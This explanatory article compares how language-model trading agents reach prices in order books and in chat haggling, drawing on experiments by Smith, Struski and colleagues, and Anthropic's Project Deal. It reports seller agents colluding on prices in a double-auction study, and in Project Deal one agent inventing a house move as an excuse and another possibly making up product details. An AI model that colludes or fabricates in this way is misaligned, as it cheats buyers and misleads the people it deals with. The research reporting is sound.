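# How language-model agents bargain over prices in chat, and how this differs from trading through an order book

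## How does a market find a price, by order book or by conversation?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to take actions as well as answer questions. A trading agent buys or sells for a person or a firm. Its owner tells it in ordinary prose what to trade and what the good is worth. At each turn, the surrounding software gives the model a written account of the market so far, and the model returns a price to post, a message to send, or a decision to accept or stop.

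Language-model agents can arrive at a price through an order book, a public list of standing bids and asks in which trades happen automatically when a bid meets an ask. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) cites an estimate that more than half of the world's financial markets use electronic order books. Agents can also haggle in free text. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long market in which each of 69 employees had a copy of its model Claude haggle for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the agents listed, negotiated over and sold real belongings in Slack, an office messaging service.

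Traders face the same difficulty in an order book as in a conversation, because each knows what the good is worth to its own side but has to guess what it is worth to the others.

### Limits, surplus and the competitive price

A buyer's reservation price is the most the buyer will pay, and a seller's is the least the seller will accept. In ordinary life these limits are vague, so experimenters assign them. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, gave each student in a classroom market a card showing a reservation price that nobody else could see. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, give each language-model agent its reservation price in the instructions, tell it that no one else knows the number, and define its profit as the gap between that number and the price at which it trades.

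Suppose a buyer with limit b and a seller with limit s trade at price p. The buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s. Together they gain

(b − p) + (p − s) = b − s

and the price has dropped out. This sum is the surplus of the trade. Haggling over the price moves surplus from one side to the other without changing its size. If the buyer would go up to 100, the seller would go down to 60, and they settle at 70, the surplus is 40 and the buyer keeps 30 of it, a share of three quarters.

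The bargaining range, also called the zone of possible agreement, runs from the seller's limit, s, to the buyer's limit, b. If b is below s, there is no range, and any deal leaves at least one party worse off than not trading. Economists call such a deal individually irrational. Walking away is therefore sometimes the correct result. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, stress that neither party can tell at the outset whether a range exists, because both limits are private.

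When there are several buyers and sellers, there is also the question of who should trade. The competitive equilibrium is the price and quantity at which the amount buyers want equals the amount sellers offer. At that price, the sellers with the lowest costs supply the buyers with the highest values, and the total surplus is as large as it can be. An experimenter who has assigned the limits can easily calculate this point, but the traders can't because each knows only its own limit.

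Researchers then check how close the market came. Allocative efficiency is the surplus the traders realised as a share of the largest surplus available:

efficiency = 100 × (sum of b − s over all completed trades) / (largest sum that any set of trades could reach)

Price dispersion is how far the prices of the same good spread around the competitive price. Smith's measure for it, which Struski and colleagues also use, is

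α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀

where P₀ is the equilibrium price and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the trade prices around P₀: take each price's distance from P₀, square it, average the squares, take the root. Smith deliberately measured from the equilibrium price and not from the average price. A market in which every trade closes at the same wrong price therefore still scores badly.

### How an order book makes a trade

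*Quasi-Centralized Limit Order Books* (2015) defines an order as a commitment to buy at no more than a stated price, or to sell at no less, up to a stated quantity. Orders with no match on arrival stay in the book. The spread is the gap between the highest standing bid and the lowest standing ask.

Struski and colleagues built a simplified order book for language models, in which each trader can buy or sell one unit per round. The software randomly picks an agent that has not yet traded and asks whether it will post a price. Suppose the best bid is $1.80 and the best ask is $2.20, a spread of 40 cents, and the software picks a buyer.

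- A bid of $1.80 or less has no effect. The exchange rejects it because it fails to improve on the standing bid.
- A bid of $1.90 improves the quote. It becomes the new standing bid, the spread narrows to 30 cents, and the buyer waits for a seller to come down to it.
- A bid of $2.20 or more crosses the spread. The trade happens at once, and both parties leave the market until the next round.

The same rules apply to sellers in reverse. A buyer who bids $2.50 in this position still pays only $2.20, because the trade takes the price of the order that was already waiting. Hasbrouck (2015) gives the same rule for real exchanges in *Limit order markets*, a set of lecture notes on exchange trading. Real exchanges also handle quantities and rank waiting orders. The best price goes first, displayed orders usually go ahead of hidden ones, and the earliest order goes first among those that are otherwise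 equal.

On each turn, a trader has to weigh price against certainty of trading. An order that waits in the book may get a better price than one that crosses the spread, but it may never trade.

The agents in Struski and colleagues' market all see the same numbers, namely the two standing quotes and a history of every offer posted, including those the exchange rejected. (Most real exchanges charge for access to the live book, according to Hasbrouck.) Each agent also sees its own limit and a record of its own moves, but it never learns another trader's limit and cannot attach an explanation to a bid. No one has to judge whether a deal has taken place, because orders are binding and the matching program only has to compare two prices.

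An order book is one form of double auction, a market in which buyers submit bids and sellers submit asks. A double auction can also clear all its orders at once instead of trading continuously, in what is known as a call market. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, ran a call market with language-model agents. The agents submit sealed prices. The software ranks the bids from the highest down and the asks from the lowest up, then pairs them off for as long as the bid is at least as high as the ask.

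### How a conversation makes a trade

A typical haggle in Project Deal began when one agent posted that it was looking for any bike and had up to $100 to spend. Another agent asked around $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike that needed some work. The buyer's agent pointed to the tires and the latch and offered $55. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer's agent agreed.

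Most chat negotiations begin with a listing, followed by a reply with a price, a counteroffer, an acceptance and a confirmation, though here the buyer posted the listing. In Project Deal, the agents drew up and confirmed the deal without going back to the employees they represented, who later met to swap the goods. Anthropic gave the agents no fixed protocol for these steps beyond taking turns in the channel.

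The $65 is the midpoint between two stated prices. It may be far from the midpoint between the two reservation prices, which can't be determined from the thread. If the buyer's agent had opened at $45 and the rest had gone the same way, the bike would have sold for $60. An opening quote in an order book can also be far from the trader's limit, but rivals on the same side can offer a better price, while in a two-party thread only the other party can push back.

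In a chat market, every trader can read the offers made in a public channel, but only the participants can read those made in a private one, such as a thread between one buyer and one seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market with private channels, in which customers' agents search a directory of businesses and message the ones they choose. At the start, the customer's agent does not know which businesses can fill the order or at what price, and the business's agent does not know the customer's budget, so they have to ask each other.

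Free text also leaves it unclear what counts as an offer. An agent that writes that similar bikes go for $40 may or may not be bidding $40. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a price in a dialogue may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the wider market, and that no program can reliably compute gains, or even detect agreement, until someone decides which it is. Most experimenters therefore add some formal structure to the conversation, but they add it in different places.

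Bergemann and colleagues completely separate messages from offers. Their agents have one command for sending a message, another for making an offer and a third for accepting or rejecting one, and only the offer and the response to it can create a deal. The seller posts a listing price, the buyer moves first, and the two alternate for at most ten rounds. In Magentic Marketplace, the business sends an order proposal listing items and prices, and the customer's agent accepts by sending a payment that includes the proposal's identifier, so the platform has a record of exactly what the customer agreed to. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, have each agent write a message together with a full contract in a fixed format. A parser, a program that extracts the contract from the text, declares a deal once both sides have proposed identical terms. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*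 (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, also uses formal offer fields alongside the free text so that software can check the contract.

These choices also determine which mistakes an agent can make. Liu and colleagues treat a deal as valid only if neither side loses by it. Struski and colleagues instruct agents to respect their limits, but their order book executes a loss-making order like any other. Bergemann and colleagues also allow loss-making deals and count how many occur. A low rate of these individually irrational deals is evidence about the agents only if the software allows such deals.

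Outside the laboratory, the law has to make agents' deals binding. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, has drafted a model law on automated contracting. It covers contracts that computer systems form without a person reviewing them, whether or not the systems behave deterministically. The UN Information Service (2024) announced the model law's adoption that July and mentioned artificial intelligence among the techniques it is meant for. A model law is a template, and it binds traders only in countries that enact it.

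In conversation, unlike in a simple order book, traders can bargain over things other than price. In Liu and colleagues' apartment rentals, landlord and tenant also settle the length of the lease. The price only divides the joint gain between them, but the other terms can change its size. If the landlord gains more from a longer lease than the tenant loses, agreeing on one increases the joint gain, and they may find this out by talking. Traders using an order book exchange units so alike that they have only price and quantity to agree on.

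### The same six traders in both markets

Suppose three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 6, and three sellers have costs of 3, 5 and 7. Each trades at most one unit. We name each trader by their limit, so Buyer 10 would pay up to 10.

At a price of 6.50, the buyers who value a unit at 10 and 8 want to buy, and the sellers whose costs are 3 and 5 want to sell, so demand and supply are both two units. Any price between 6 and 7 would also balance the market, and 6.50 is the midpoint. These trades yield a surplus of (10 + 8) − (3 + 5) = 10, and no other set of trades yields more.

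In an order book, Buyer 6 opens with a bid of 4 and Seller 7 with an ask of 9. Buyer 8 raises the bid to 5.50, and Seller 5 lowers the ask to 7.50. Buyer 10 then bids 6.50, which Buyer 6 cannot beat without a loss. Seller 3 asks 6.50, matching Buyer 10's bid, and the two trade. The best quotes are now Buyer 8's bid of 5.50 and Seller 5's ask of 7.50. Seller 5 lowers its ask to 6.50, which Seller 7 cannot beat without a loss, and Buyer 8 accepts. The two trades at 6.50 realise the full surplus of 10. Buyer 6 and Seller 7 do not trade because no price is acceptable to both.

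The quotes in this run were chosen to give a tidy result. The rules don't require both trades to happen at the same price, and an impatient trader can reduce the gains from trade. If Buyer 10 had accepted the opening ask of 9, it would have bought from the most expensive seller, and the total gains from trade could then have been at most 9. A call market is less exposed to impatience. If everyone submits their true limits, the software pairs the buyer at 10 with the seller at 3 and the buyer at 8 with the seller at 5, then stops because the next buyer's limit of 6 is below the next seller's limit of 7. The midpoint of either successful pair is 6.50.

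In the chat market, the same six traders have to find each other. Suppose Buyer 10 answers Seller 7's listing, Buyer 8 talks to Seller 3, and Buyer 6 talks to Seller 5. Seller 7 lists at 9.50, Buyer 10 counters with 7.50, and they agree on 8.50. The other two pairs also settle halfway between the buyer's limit and the seller's.

| Pair | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
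| Buyer 10 and Seller 7 | 8.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3 |
| Buyer 8 and Seller 3 | 5.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 5 |
| Buyer 6 and Seller 5 | 5.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

There are three trades instead of two, and everyone gains, but the total surplus is 9, so efficiency is 90 percent. One unit of surplus is lost because the extra trade means producing another item at a cost of 7 and supplying another buyer who values an item at only 6.

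The three chat prices lie 2 above, 1 below and 1 below the equilibrium price of 6.50. The squares of these differences are 4, 1 and 1, their average is 2, and the square root of 2 is about 1.41. The dispersion is therefore α = 100 × 1.41 / 6.50, or about 22, compared with zero for the order book above. The average chat price is exactly 6.50, so anyone who looked only at the average would think the chat market had worked perfectly. Because the equilibrium here is a band, one could also follow Chupilkin and measure how far each price falls outside the band, which gives an average of 0.83.

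Price dispersion does not determine efficiency. If Buyer 10 buys from Seller 3 at 8 and Buyer 8 buys from Seller 5 at 5, the market realises its full surplus even though α is 23. If Buyer 10 buys from Seller 3 at 6.50 and no one else trades, α is zero but 30 percent of the surplus is lost.

Edward Chamberlin, who ran haggling markets in his classroom in the 1940s, noticed that they tended to produce more trades than theory predicts, as happened in this example. *Experimental Markets and Chamberlin's Excess Trading Conjecture* (Bergstrom, 2004) proves a result that explains part of this. If traders keep going until no two remaining traders could profit from a deal, and the equilibrium quantity is unique, there will be at least as many trades as in equilibrium. If there were fewer, some buyer and some seller who would both trade in equilibrium would still be idle. That buyer's value would exceed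 that seller's cost, so the two could still profit from a deal, and trading would not have finished.

If the six traders keep dealing until no profitable deal remains, their total surplus is either 9 or 10, whoever pairs with whom. Poor matching alone can therefore lower the surplus by at most 1, and cannot explain a chat market with these limits that realises only 6 or 7. In such a market, at least one buyer and seller who could both have gained did not trade, either because they never met or because they met and could not agree.

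An order book and a chat market differ first in who sees the prices. In the chat example, Buyer 10 pays 8.50 in one thread while Seller 3 accepts 5.50 in another, though both would have done better trading with each other at any price in between. An order book would show both quotes to everyone. In private threads neither trader can know what it is missing, and a public channel falls in between, because an agent can use the other prices if it reads the other conversations. The second difference is whether words accompany the prices. The remark about the bike's tires may have won a few dollars, or the numbers alone might have led to the same $65. The third is whether traders are matched by rule or by search. An order book always offers the best standing price, while a chat agent trades with whomever it has found.

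Comparing a chat market directly with an order book changes all three at once, so it can't show which one matters. Some experiments isolate one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* includes a version without text, where agents exchange only structured offers, with fixed fields such as price and quantity. Chupilkin keeps values, costs and instructions the same under five sets of trading rules. One set pairs buyers and sellers at random and allows each side a single proposal. This setup is bilateral bargaining without conversation or search, which limits how much it can show about agents that haggle in chat.

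## Do language-model agents reach the competitive price through an order book?

Human traders reach the competitive price quickly, even when each knows only their own limit. In the first of Smith's 1962 tests, eleven students acted as buyers and eleven as sellers. On each side the limits ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, so supply equaled demand at $2.00, with six trades. Anyone could raise a hand and call out a price, and anyone on the other side could accept it. When offers stopped leading to deals, the experimenter made one or two final calls, closed the round and opened the next with the same limits.

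The students, who earned no money from trading, traded at an average price of $1.80 in the first round and $2.03 in the fifth. Price dispersion, α, fell from 11.8 to 3.5, so the typical distance from the equilibrium price of $2.00 shrank from about 24 cents to 7. Buyers with limits below $2.00 and sellers with limits above it should not trade at that price, and none of them traded except one buyer and one seller in the fourth round.

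### What the rules achieve without skilled traders

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) replaced human traders with programs that submitted random bids and asks. The programs had no goal and learned nothing. Their only constraint was that they could not buy above their value or sell below their cost. Allocative efficiency still came close to 100 percent, and Gode and Sunder concluded that it comes largely from the structure of the double auction rather than from the traders' judgement.

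This happens because the auction trades at the best quotes, which are more likely to come from buyers with high limits and sellers with low costs. For example, a random buyer who can bid up to $3.25 is much more likely to hold the best bid at any moment than one who can bid only up to $1.00. Random bidders also trade whenever a draw crosses the spread, rather than holding out for a better price.

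The rules have less effect on the price. *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders*, a commentary on this research, notes that markets of random bidders were significantly more volatile than human ones, although their average prices and quantities approached the equilibrium. The programs drew their bids from the same distribution in every round, so they could not learn from earlier rounds as Smith's students did.

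A fall in price dispersion from round to round would suggest that language-model agents learn from the prices they see. High efficiency would prove little, since random bidding can achieve it, but low efficiency would mean that the agents are doing something that prevents trades random bidding tends to produce.

### Language models in Smith's market

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, Jia and Yuan (2024) gave Smith's 22 cards to separate sessions of ChatGPT-4. Their software picked a session at random, recorded any price it posted, and declared a trade whenever a recorded bid and ask crossed. A round ended if no agent posted a new price after three final calls, and the software then reported the round's trades to the agents.

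The market completed six trades in each of four rounds and five in the other. Average prices stayed between $2.02 and $2.20. Jia and Yuan reported convergence coefficients of 4.17, 20.00, 11.33, 11.83 and 2.67 for the five rounds, and took the lack of a steady decline to mean that language models cannot adapt from one round to the next. One series of five numbers is weak evidence for that, and the last number is lower than the students' 3.5. The coefficients may also not be strictly comparable with Smith's. Each equals, within rounding, a whole number of cents divided by the number of trades, as it would if it were the average absolute difference between trade prices and $2.00. Such an average is never larger than the standard deviation Smith used.

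In 2026, Struski and colleagues used the same cards with newer models, repeated runs and a stricter order book. Unlike Jia and Yuan's software, theirs rejects any quote that doesn't improve on the best standing one. Each market had 22 agents, all copies of the same model: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran each market ten times. Each run had five rounds of at most 300 turns, and each turn went to one randomly chosen agent.

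| Traders | Round | Trades | Average price | Dispersion (α) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1962 | 1 | 5 | $1.80 | 11.8 | not reported |
| | 2 | 5 | $1.86 | 8.1 | not reported |
| | 3 | 5 | $2.02 | 5.2 | not reported |
| | 4 | 7 | $2.03 | 5.5 | not reported |
| | 5 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5 | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1 | 5.5 | $2.33 | 27.6 | 79% |
| | 2 | 5.7 | $2.29 | 18.2 | 86% |
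| | 3 | 5.7 | $2.20 | 12.6 | 89% |
| | 4 | 5.8 | $2.19 | 13.6 | 89% |
| | 5 | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 5.4 | $1.94 | 24.7 | 83% |
| | 2 | 4.6 | $2.26 | 20.6 | 70% |
| | 3 | 3.9 | $2.18 | 25.7 | 66% |
| | 4 | 3.3 | $2.26 | 20.9 | 58% |
| | 5 | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 2.6 | $2.00 | 20.1 | 47% |
| | 2 | 3.8 | $1.87 | 22.1 | 59% |
| | 3 | 3.0 | $1.96 | 18.6 | 56% |
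| | 4 | 2.2 | $2.13 | 18.8 | 36% |
| | 5 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6 | 67% |

None of the three models fully converged. The smallest, GPT-5.4 mini, came closest. Its prices moved toward $2.00, their dispersion fell by more than half, and efficiency reached 91 percent. This is some evidence against Jia and Yuan's view that language models cannot adapt between rounds. After five rounds, though, its prices were still about as dispersed as the students' prices had been after one round.

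GPT-5.4's average prices were often close to $2.00, but its markets left between a third and almost two thirds of the surplus unrealised. Individual prices were also widely scattered, with a dispersion of about 20, which means they were typically about 40 cents from equilibrium.

If the best buyer trades with the best seller, the second best with the second best, and so on, the gains from the six trades are $2.50, $2.00, $1.50, $1.00, $0.50 and zero. The largest possible surplus is therefore $7.50 a round. Because the sixth trade adds nothing, a market that makes only five trades can still be fully efficient, and the students lost no surplus by stopping at five.

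GPT-5.4 averaged about $1.32 of surplus per trade over its five rounds, compared with about $1.23 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $1.13 for GPT-5.4 mini. The large gaps in efficiency between the models therefore come from how many trades they completed. The most valuable trades didn't reliably come first. Randomly pairing the six buyers and six sellers who trade in equilibrium would give $1.25 per trade, close to what the two larger models achieved. When a round ends early, the missed trades are therefore about as valuable as the completed ones.

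### How one-cent steps stall a market

A typical run starts with an offer that would give its maker a reasonable profit, though the price varies widely between runs. The other agents then improve on the standing quotes, nearly always by one cent. This makes sense for each agent individually, because one cent is enough to hold the best quote and any larger step gives away profit. Crossing the spread gives away even more, because the agent has to accept the other side's price, so each agent does better if someone on the other side crosses instead.

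Struski and colleagues found large differences in how wide a spread the models would cross. Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed when the spread was about 50 cents on average, while GPT-5.4 mostly waited until it was close to zero.

Suppose, for example, that the best bid is $1.50, the best ask is $2.50, and every agent the software picks improves the quote on its side by one cent if it can do so without risking a loss. Closing the spread takes about 100 improvements, but more turns than that, because the software often picks agents that cannot improve the quote, such as a buyer with a limit of $1.25. At first 14 of the 22 agents can improve a quote, and once the bid passes $1.75 and the ask falls below $2.25, only 12 can. The first trade therefore takes about 170 turns on average, more than half the round. If agents accepted the other side's quote once the spread narrowed to 50 cents, it would take about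 80.

GPT-5.4's markets behaved much like this. The agents spent their turns on one-cent improvements, and the round often ended before they had traded. The market could lose half its surplus just because each agent waited for another to concede, even if none of them made a loss or misread the rules. Random bidders don't have this problem, because they don't wait for a better price.

Agents that cross the spread sooner can still trade at scattered prices. When the spread is 50 cents, a buyer that crosses it pays 50 cents more than a seller that crosses it would receive, so the price depends heavily on which side crosses first. This may be one reason Gemini 3.1 Pro's prices were as scattered in the last round as in the first. Its number of trades also fell over the first four rounds, which its tendency to cross the spread doesn't explain.

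GPT-5.4 mini conceded more as a buyer than as a seller. More than 90 percent of its sellers' improvements were one-cent steps, but nearly 40 percent of its buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents. Buyers crossed the spread when it was around 25 cents, while sellers mostly waited for it to close. Because the two sides have mirror-image limits, this asymmetry has to come from the model. The buyers' concessions probably explain both why the market kept trading and why the average price stayed above $2.00.

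The first quote in an experiment also has too much influence. A seller who follows an ask of $3.00 has to go below it, so the sellers' quotes depend on it. Buyers, who don't have this constraint, could open with a low bid and raise it if nobody accepts, but GPT-5.4's agents almost never tried this. Whichever side moved second, nearly all of its opening offers were exactly at the agents' reservation prices, which left them no profit. With GPT-5.4 mini, the pattern partly reversed, and in some runs the side that moved first opened at its reservation prices.

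These two habits can occur together. Suppose a seller opens by asking $3.00, and a buyer with a limit of $2.50 responds by bidding the full $2.50. A seller with a cost of $1.50 could accept that bid and make a profit of $1.00. If it asks $2.99 instead, no trade occurs.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) also saw first quotes shape whole trading sessions, so they started every session with randomly generated bids between $80 and $85 and asks between $95 and $100. They mainly studied whether sellers collude, and found that sellers did so more when they could message one another. They also describe tacit collusion, in which sellers coordinate without discussing it. For example, a seller lowers its ask by one cent while the market is at a standstill to signal that it wants to cooperate.

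Struski and colleagues question that reading because agents in their market, who could not send messages, also normally competed in one-cent steps. A one-cent cut alone is therefore consistent with either coordination or competition. They also doubt that prices above equilibrium are a sign of collusion, since agents may fail to reach equilibrium even without colluding. Agrawal and colleagues did have evidence besides prices, because they used another model to score the sellers' written reasoning for attempts to coordinate.

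Of the three models Struski and colleagues tested, only Gemini 3.1 Pro exposed its reasoning. The researchers compared the words it used before making small price improvements and before crossing the spread. Words such as "strategic", "maximize" and "increment" were more typical before small improvements, while "secure", "guarantee" and "immediate" were more typical before crossings. This fits an agent that first protects its margin and later prioritizes completing the trade. It doesn't establish what triggers the switch, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its decision.

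### The time limit, the instructions and the size of the model

The 300-turn limit may explain some of the failure. Struski and colleagues accept that longer rounds could produce more trades, but argue that speed matters in itself, because a market loses surplus for as long as it is away from equilibrium. The agents also could not easily manage their time, because their instructions mentioned a cap on orders without giving its size, and they received no final calls like those that warned the students to settle.

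Results from Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the number of rounds matters. They had five buyers and five sellers each submit one price per round, and matched the highest bids with the lowest asks at the end of the round. Sessions of 20 rounds were sometimes too short for bids and asks to meet, and sessions of more than 50 stagnated after bids and asks had met. The researchers settled on 30 rounds.

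Many possible trades still didn't happen. The buyers all valued a lot at $100 and the sellers all valued it at $80, so every trade between them was profitable, and 150 could take place in a session. Without messages between sellers, total seller profit averaged $613 per session and the average trade price was $87.71, a margin of $7.71. Dividing the profit by the margin gives roughly 80 trades, a little over half of those possible. This estimate is rough because profit varied a lot between sessions.

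Agrawal and colleagues' data are less useful for judging the price itself, because all buyers in their market share one limit and all sellers share another, so any price between $80 and $100 balances it. They used the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price and found that sellers without a message channel did not ask for more than this after the first ten rounds. An ask of $95 would be above this midpoint but still within the competitive range.

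The instructions are another possible cause. Smith told his buyers that they should be entirely willing to pay their full limit if the alternative was to go without, and he gave sellers the equivalent instruction. Struski and colleagues' agents were told only to maximise profit, with no guidance on how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading.

In one of Smith's experiments, every seller had a cost of $3.10, so sellers made no profit at the equilibrium price. Prices settled about 20 cents above it. He later ran the same design with real money, paying traders their profits plus five cents for each deal, and by the third round every trade took place at $3.10. A similar reward might also get language-model agents to cross the spread, but Struski and colleagues did not vary the agents' incentives or instructions.

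The human benchmark is also weak because it is a single classroom session compared with averages of ten runs. Smith's other markets had different limits, and their results varied widely. A graduate class in economic theory began with a dispersion of 2.0 and got down to 0.6, while another group started at 53.8 and was still at 9.4 in its fourth and last round. But dispersion tended to fall from round to round in all of Smith's tests except the one in which only sellers could quote prices. Of the three language models, only GPT-5.4 mini reproduced that trend.

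Struski and colleagues' experiment does not establish that smaller models make better traders, because only one pair of its models differs mainly in size, and the researchers warn that they did not design the test to isolate the effect of size. In the continuous double auction, one of five sets of rules Chupilkin tested, the larger GPT-5 realised 89.1 percent of the surplus, compared with 80.4 percent for GPT-5 mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 realised 81.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 35.2 percent.

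The rules may explain the reversal. Chupilkin's agents each had one turn per round, in which they could accept the best standing offer, post their own or pass. They therefore could not improve on each other's offers by one cent dozens of times, the habit that hurt GPT-5.4 most. But the models and the limits also differed, and only an experiment that varied size and turn limits separately could settle the question.

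### When agents can calculate the right price

In another group of experiments, language-model agents trade a share instead of an ordinary good. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used a design known for producing bubbles among human traders. Each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 per round with equal probability, or 0.7 on average, and cash earns 5 percent interest. A share is therefore worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14, and the experimenters buy back all shares at that price at the end. The agents submit their orders together each round, as in a call market.

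Here some models traded much closer to the correct price of 14 than people did. In markets made up of 20 copies of one model, the mean squared distance from 14 was 0.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for GPT-4o, so prices were typically less than one unit away. For the average price in 19 human markets, it was about 430, or roughly 21 units away. Other models did worse. Grok-2's prices formed a bubble and crashed, GPT-3.5's kept rising, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's were well below 14 before they corrected.

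Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used the same dividends, interest rate and buyback price with fourteen newer models and got results that looked much more human. The agents based their forecasts too heavily on recent price changes, and their markets formed bubbles. During the bubbles, agents wrote about following the momentum and riding the bubble. Instructions that discouraged these habits made the bubbles significantly smaller, and instructions that encouraged the habits made the bubbles larger. Whether prices stay close to 14 therefore depends on the model and its instructions, and newer models don't necessarily keep them closer.

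Neither result contradicts the failures in the order book, because the task is different. An agent can calculate the value of 14 from its instructions without learning anything about the other traders. In Smith's market, a trader can't calculate the $2.00 price from a single card. The price has to emerge from the offers of people or agents who know different things, and withholding an offer keeps some of that information from the market.

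Language-model bidders can do well when the rules leave little room for waiting. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) compared them with random bidders and bandit algorithms in repeated double auctions for electricity between neighbours on a local grid. Bandit algorithms learn by trial and error which prices earn the most. The language-model bidders completed more trades and earned more surplus in the early rounds, while the bandit algorithms needed the equivalent of about 40 days to find good prices. When the market changed, the language-model bidders adjusted immediately. The comparison included no human traders, so it doesn't test language models against Smith's benchmark.

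*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) removes the waiting problem by including a market maker, a participant that always quotes both a buying and a selling price, here with a fixed spread of 0.5 percent. The language-model agents trade alongside programs that place random orders. As the share of language-model agents rose, prices tracked the asset's value more closely with all three models tested. The models improved prices by different amounts, and their ranking depended on how aggressively they placed orders when the price differed from their estimate of the asset's value. The market maker's narrow spread made these orders cheap, whereas an agent in Struski and colleagues' order book might have to give up 50 cents to trade immediately.

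## What prices come out when agents haggle in a public chat channel?

Language-model agents sometimes make large concessions when they haggle in chat. In the folding-bike sale from Anthropic's Project Deal, each side moved its price by $10 in a single message, while the agents in Struski and colleagues' order book usually moved theirs by one cent. Anthropic chose which negotiations to publish, so they may not be typical, but its price statistics cover 782 deals over real belongings, 186 of which were honored.

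### From an interview to a listing

Claude first interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they hoped to buy and what they would pay, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. It also gave each participant a $100 budget. Afterwards, each participant received a gift card worth $100 plus what their agent had earned from sales, minus what it had spent.

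The software called on the agents in random order. An agent could use its turn to list an item, make an offer on someone else's, or close a deal. Owners could not step in or veto anything, an arrangement that Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment.

Four copies of this market ran at the same time, each in its own Slack channel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only the deals from one all-Opus run counted. Participants could watch that channel and one of the mixed ones, but they learned which one counted and how the two differed only after answering a survey.

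In the real run, the agents struck 186 deals across more than 500 listings, worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 a deal. Participants averaged just over five deals each, counting both purchases and sales. Across all four runs, the median price was $12.00 and the mean was $20.05, because most items were cheap and a few expensive ones raised the average.

Some goods had no obvious going rate. One owner let her agent buy itself a gift for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. It mentioned the $5 limit in the same message, which a tough seller could have used to ask for more. In the exchange Anthropic published, the seller's agent replied enthusiastically and made no counteroffer. Another agent offered a free day with its owner's dog. The agents discussed this at length even though the price was zero, and one apologised for a delay by inventing a recent move to a new home.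 The two owners did meet, and the day with the dog took place.

### How the bike and the ruby got their prices

In the bike sale, the buyer's agent responded to the $75 asking price by suggesting that they "meet in the middle at $55". The buyer had not yet made a bid, and $55 would have been the midpoint only if the buyer had bid $35. The seller's agent did not object to calling this the middle, and the two settled at $65.

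It is also unclear where the agent got the details about the tires and latch. In the published message, the seller says only how old the bike is and that it needs some care. The agent may have found the details elsewhere in the channel or made them up.

The published exchange includes no other buyer and no other bike, so competition had no visible effect on the price, even though the channel was open to everyone.

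In an open channel, competing buyers can push a price above the seller's asking price. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and bids from several other agents raised the price to $65. In a simple order book, the first buyer to bid $60 would have got the ruby at that price, because an ask is binding. A chat listing is not binding, so the seller's agent could keep the sale open while buyers outbid each other.

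The listing had in effect become an ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. The final price depends mainly on how much the second-highest bidder will pay, so the winner's limit could have been far above $65.

In a different run, a Haiku agent listed the same ruby at $40, and a buyer talked it down to $35. The asking prices accounted for $20 of the $30 difference between the two sales. The owner had given only one interview, so the agents were probably responsible for that $20 gap. Haggling added the other $10 by raising one price by $5 and lowering the other by $5.

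If other agents were willing to pay $60 or more, they should have jumped at a listing of $40 and bid it up. Anthropic does not explain why this didn't happen. One possibility is timing. Since the software called on agents at random, a buyer whose turn came soon after the listing could have closed the deal before any rival had a chance to reply. The rivals may also have failed to notice the listing, or the agents bidding in that run may have behaved differently. An open channel makes competition possible, but a seller benefits only if other buyers read the listing and respond in time. (In a private thread they could not respond at all.)

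### What the market's efficiency depends on

Allocative efficiency can't be calculated for Project Deal because nobody knows the true reservation prices. Anthropic got asking prices and minimum acceptable prices for the items on sale from the interviews, but a buyer could hardly have named a limit for each of several hundred items that colleagues had not yet listed. The prices people give in a short interview may also differ from those they would accept when faced with a real offer.

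The number of deals is hard to interpret for the same reason. Roughly a third of the listed items sold. Perhaps no colleague wanted the rest at a price the owner would accept, or perhaps the agents missed many good matches.

One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agent had correctly worked out his taste, and may have paid well below the limit in its instructions. But if a second snowboard was worth less to him than it cost, the deal was individually irrational for him. An agent can follow its instructions and still make its owner worse off, because the instructions are a rough summary of what the owner wants.

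Smith's measure of price dispersion doesn't work here either. It requires many sales of the same good and an equilibrium price to compare them with, and most of these items were one of a kind. The nearest substitute is to compare the price of one item across the four runs. The bike sold for $65 in one run. In another, with the same buyer and seller but a Haiku agent representing the seller, it sold for $38.

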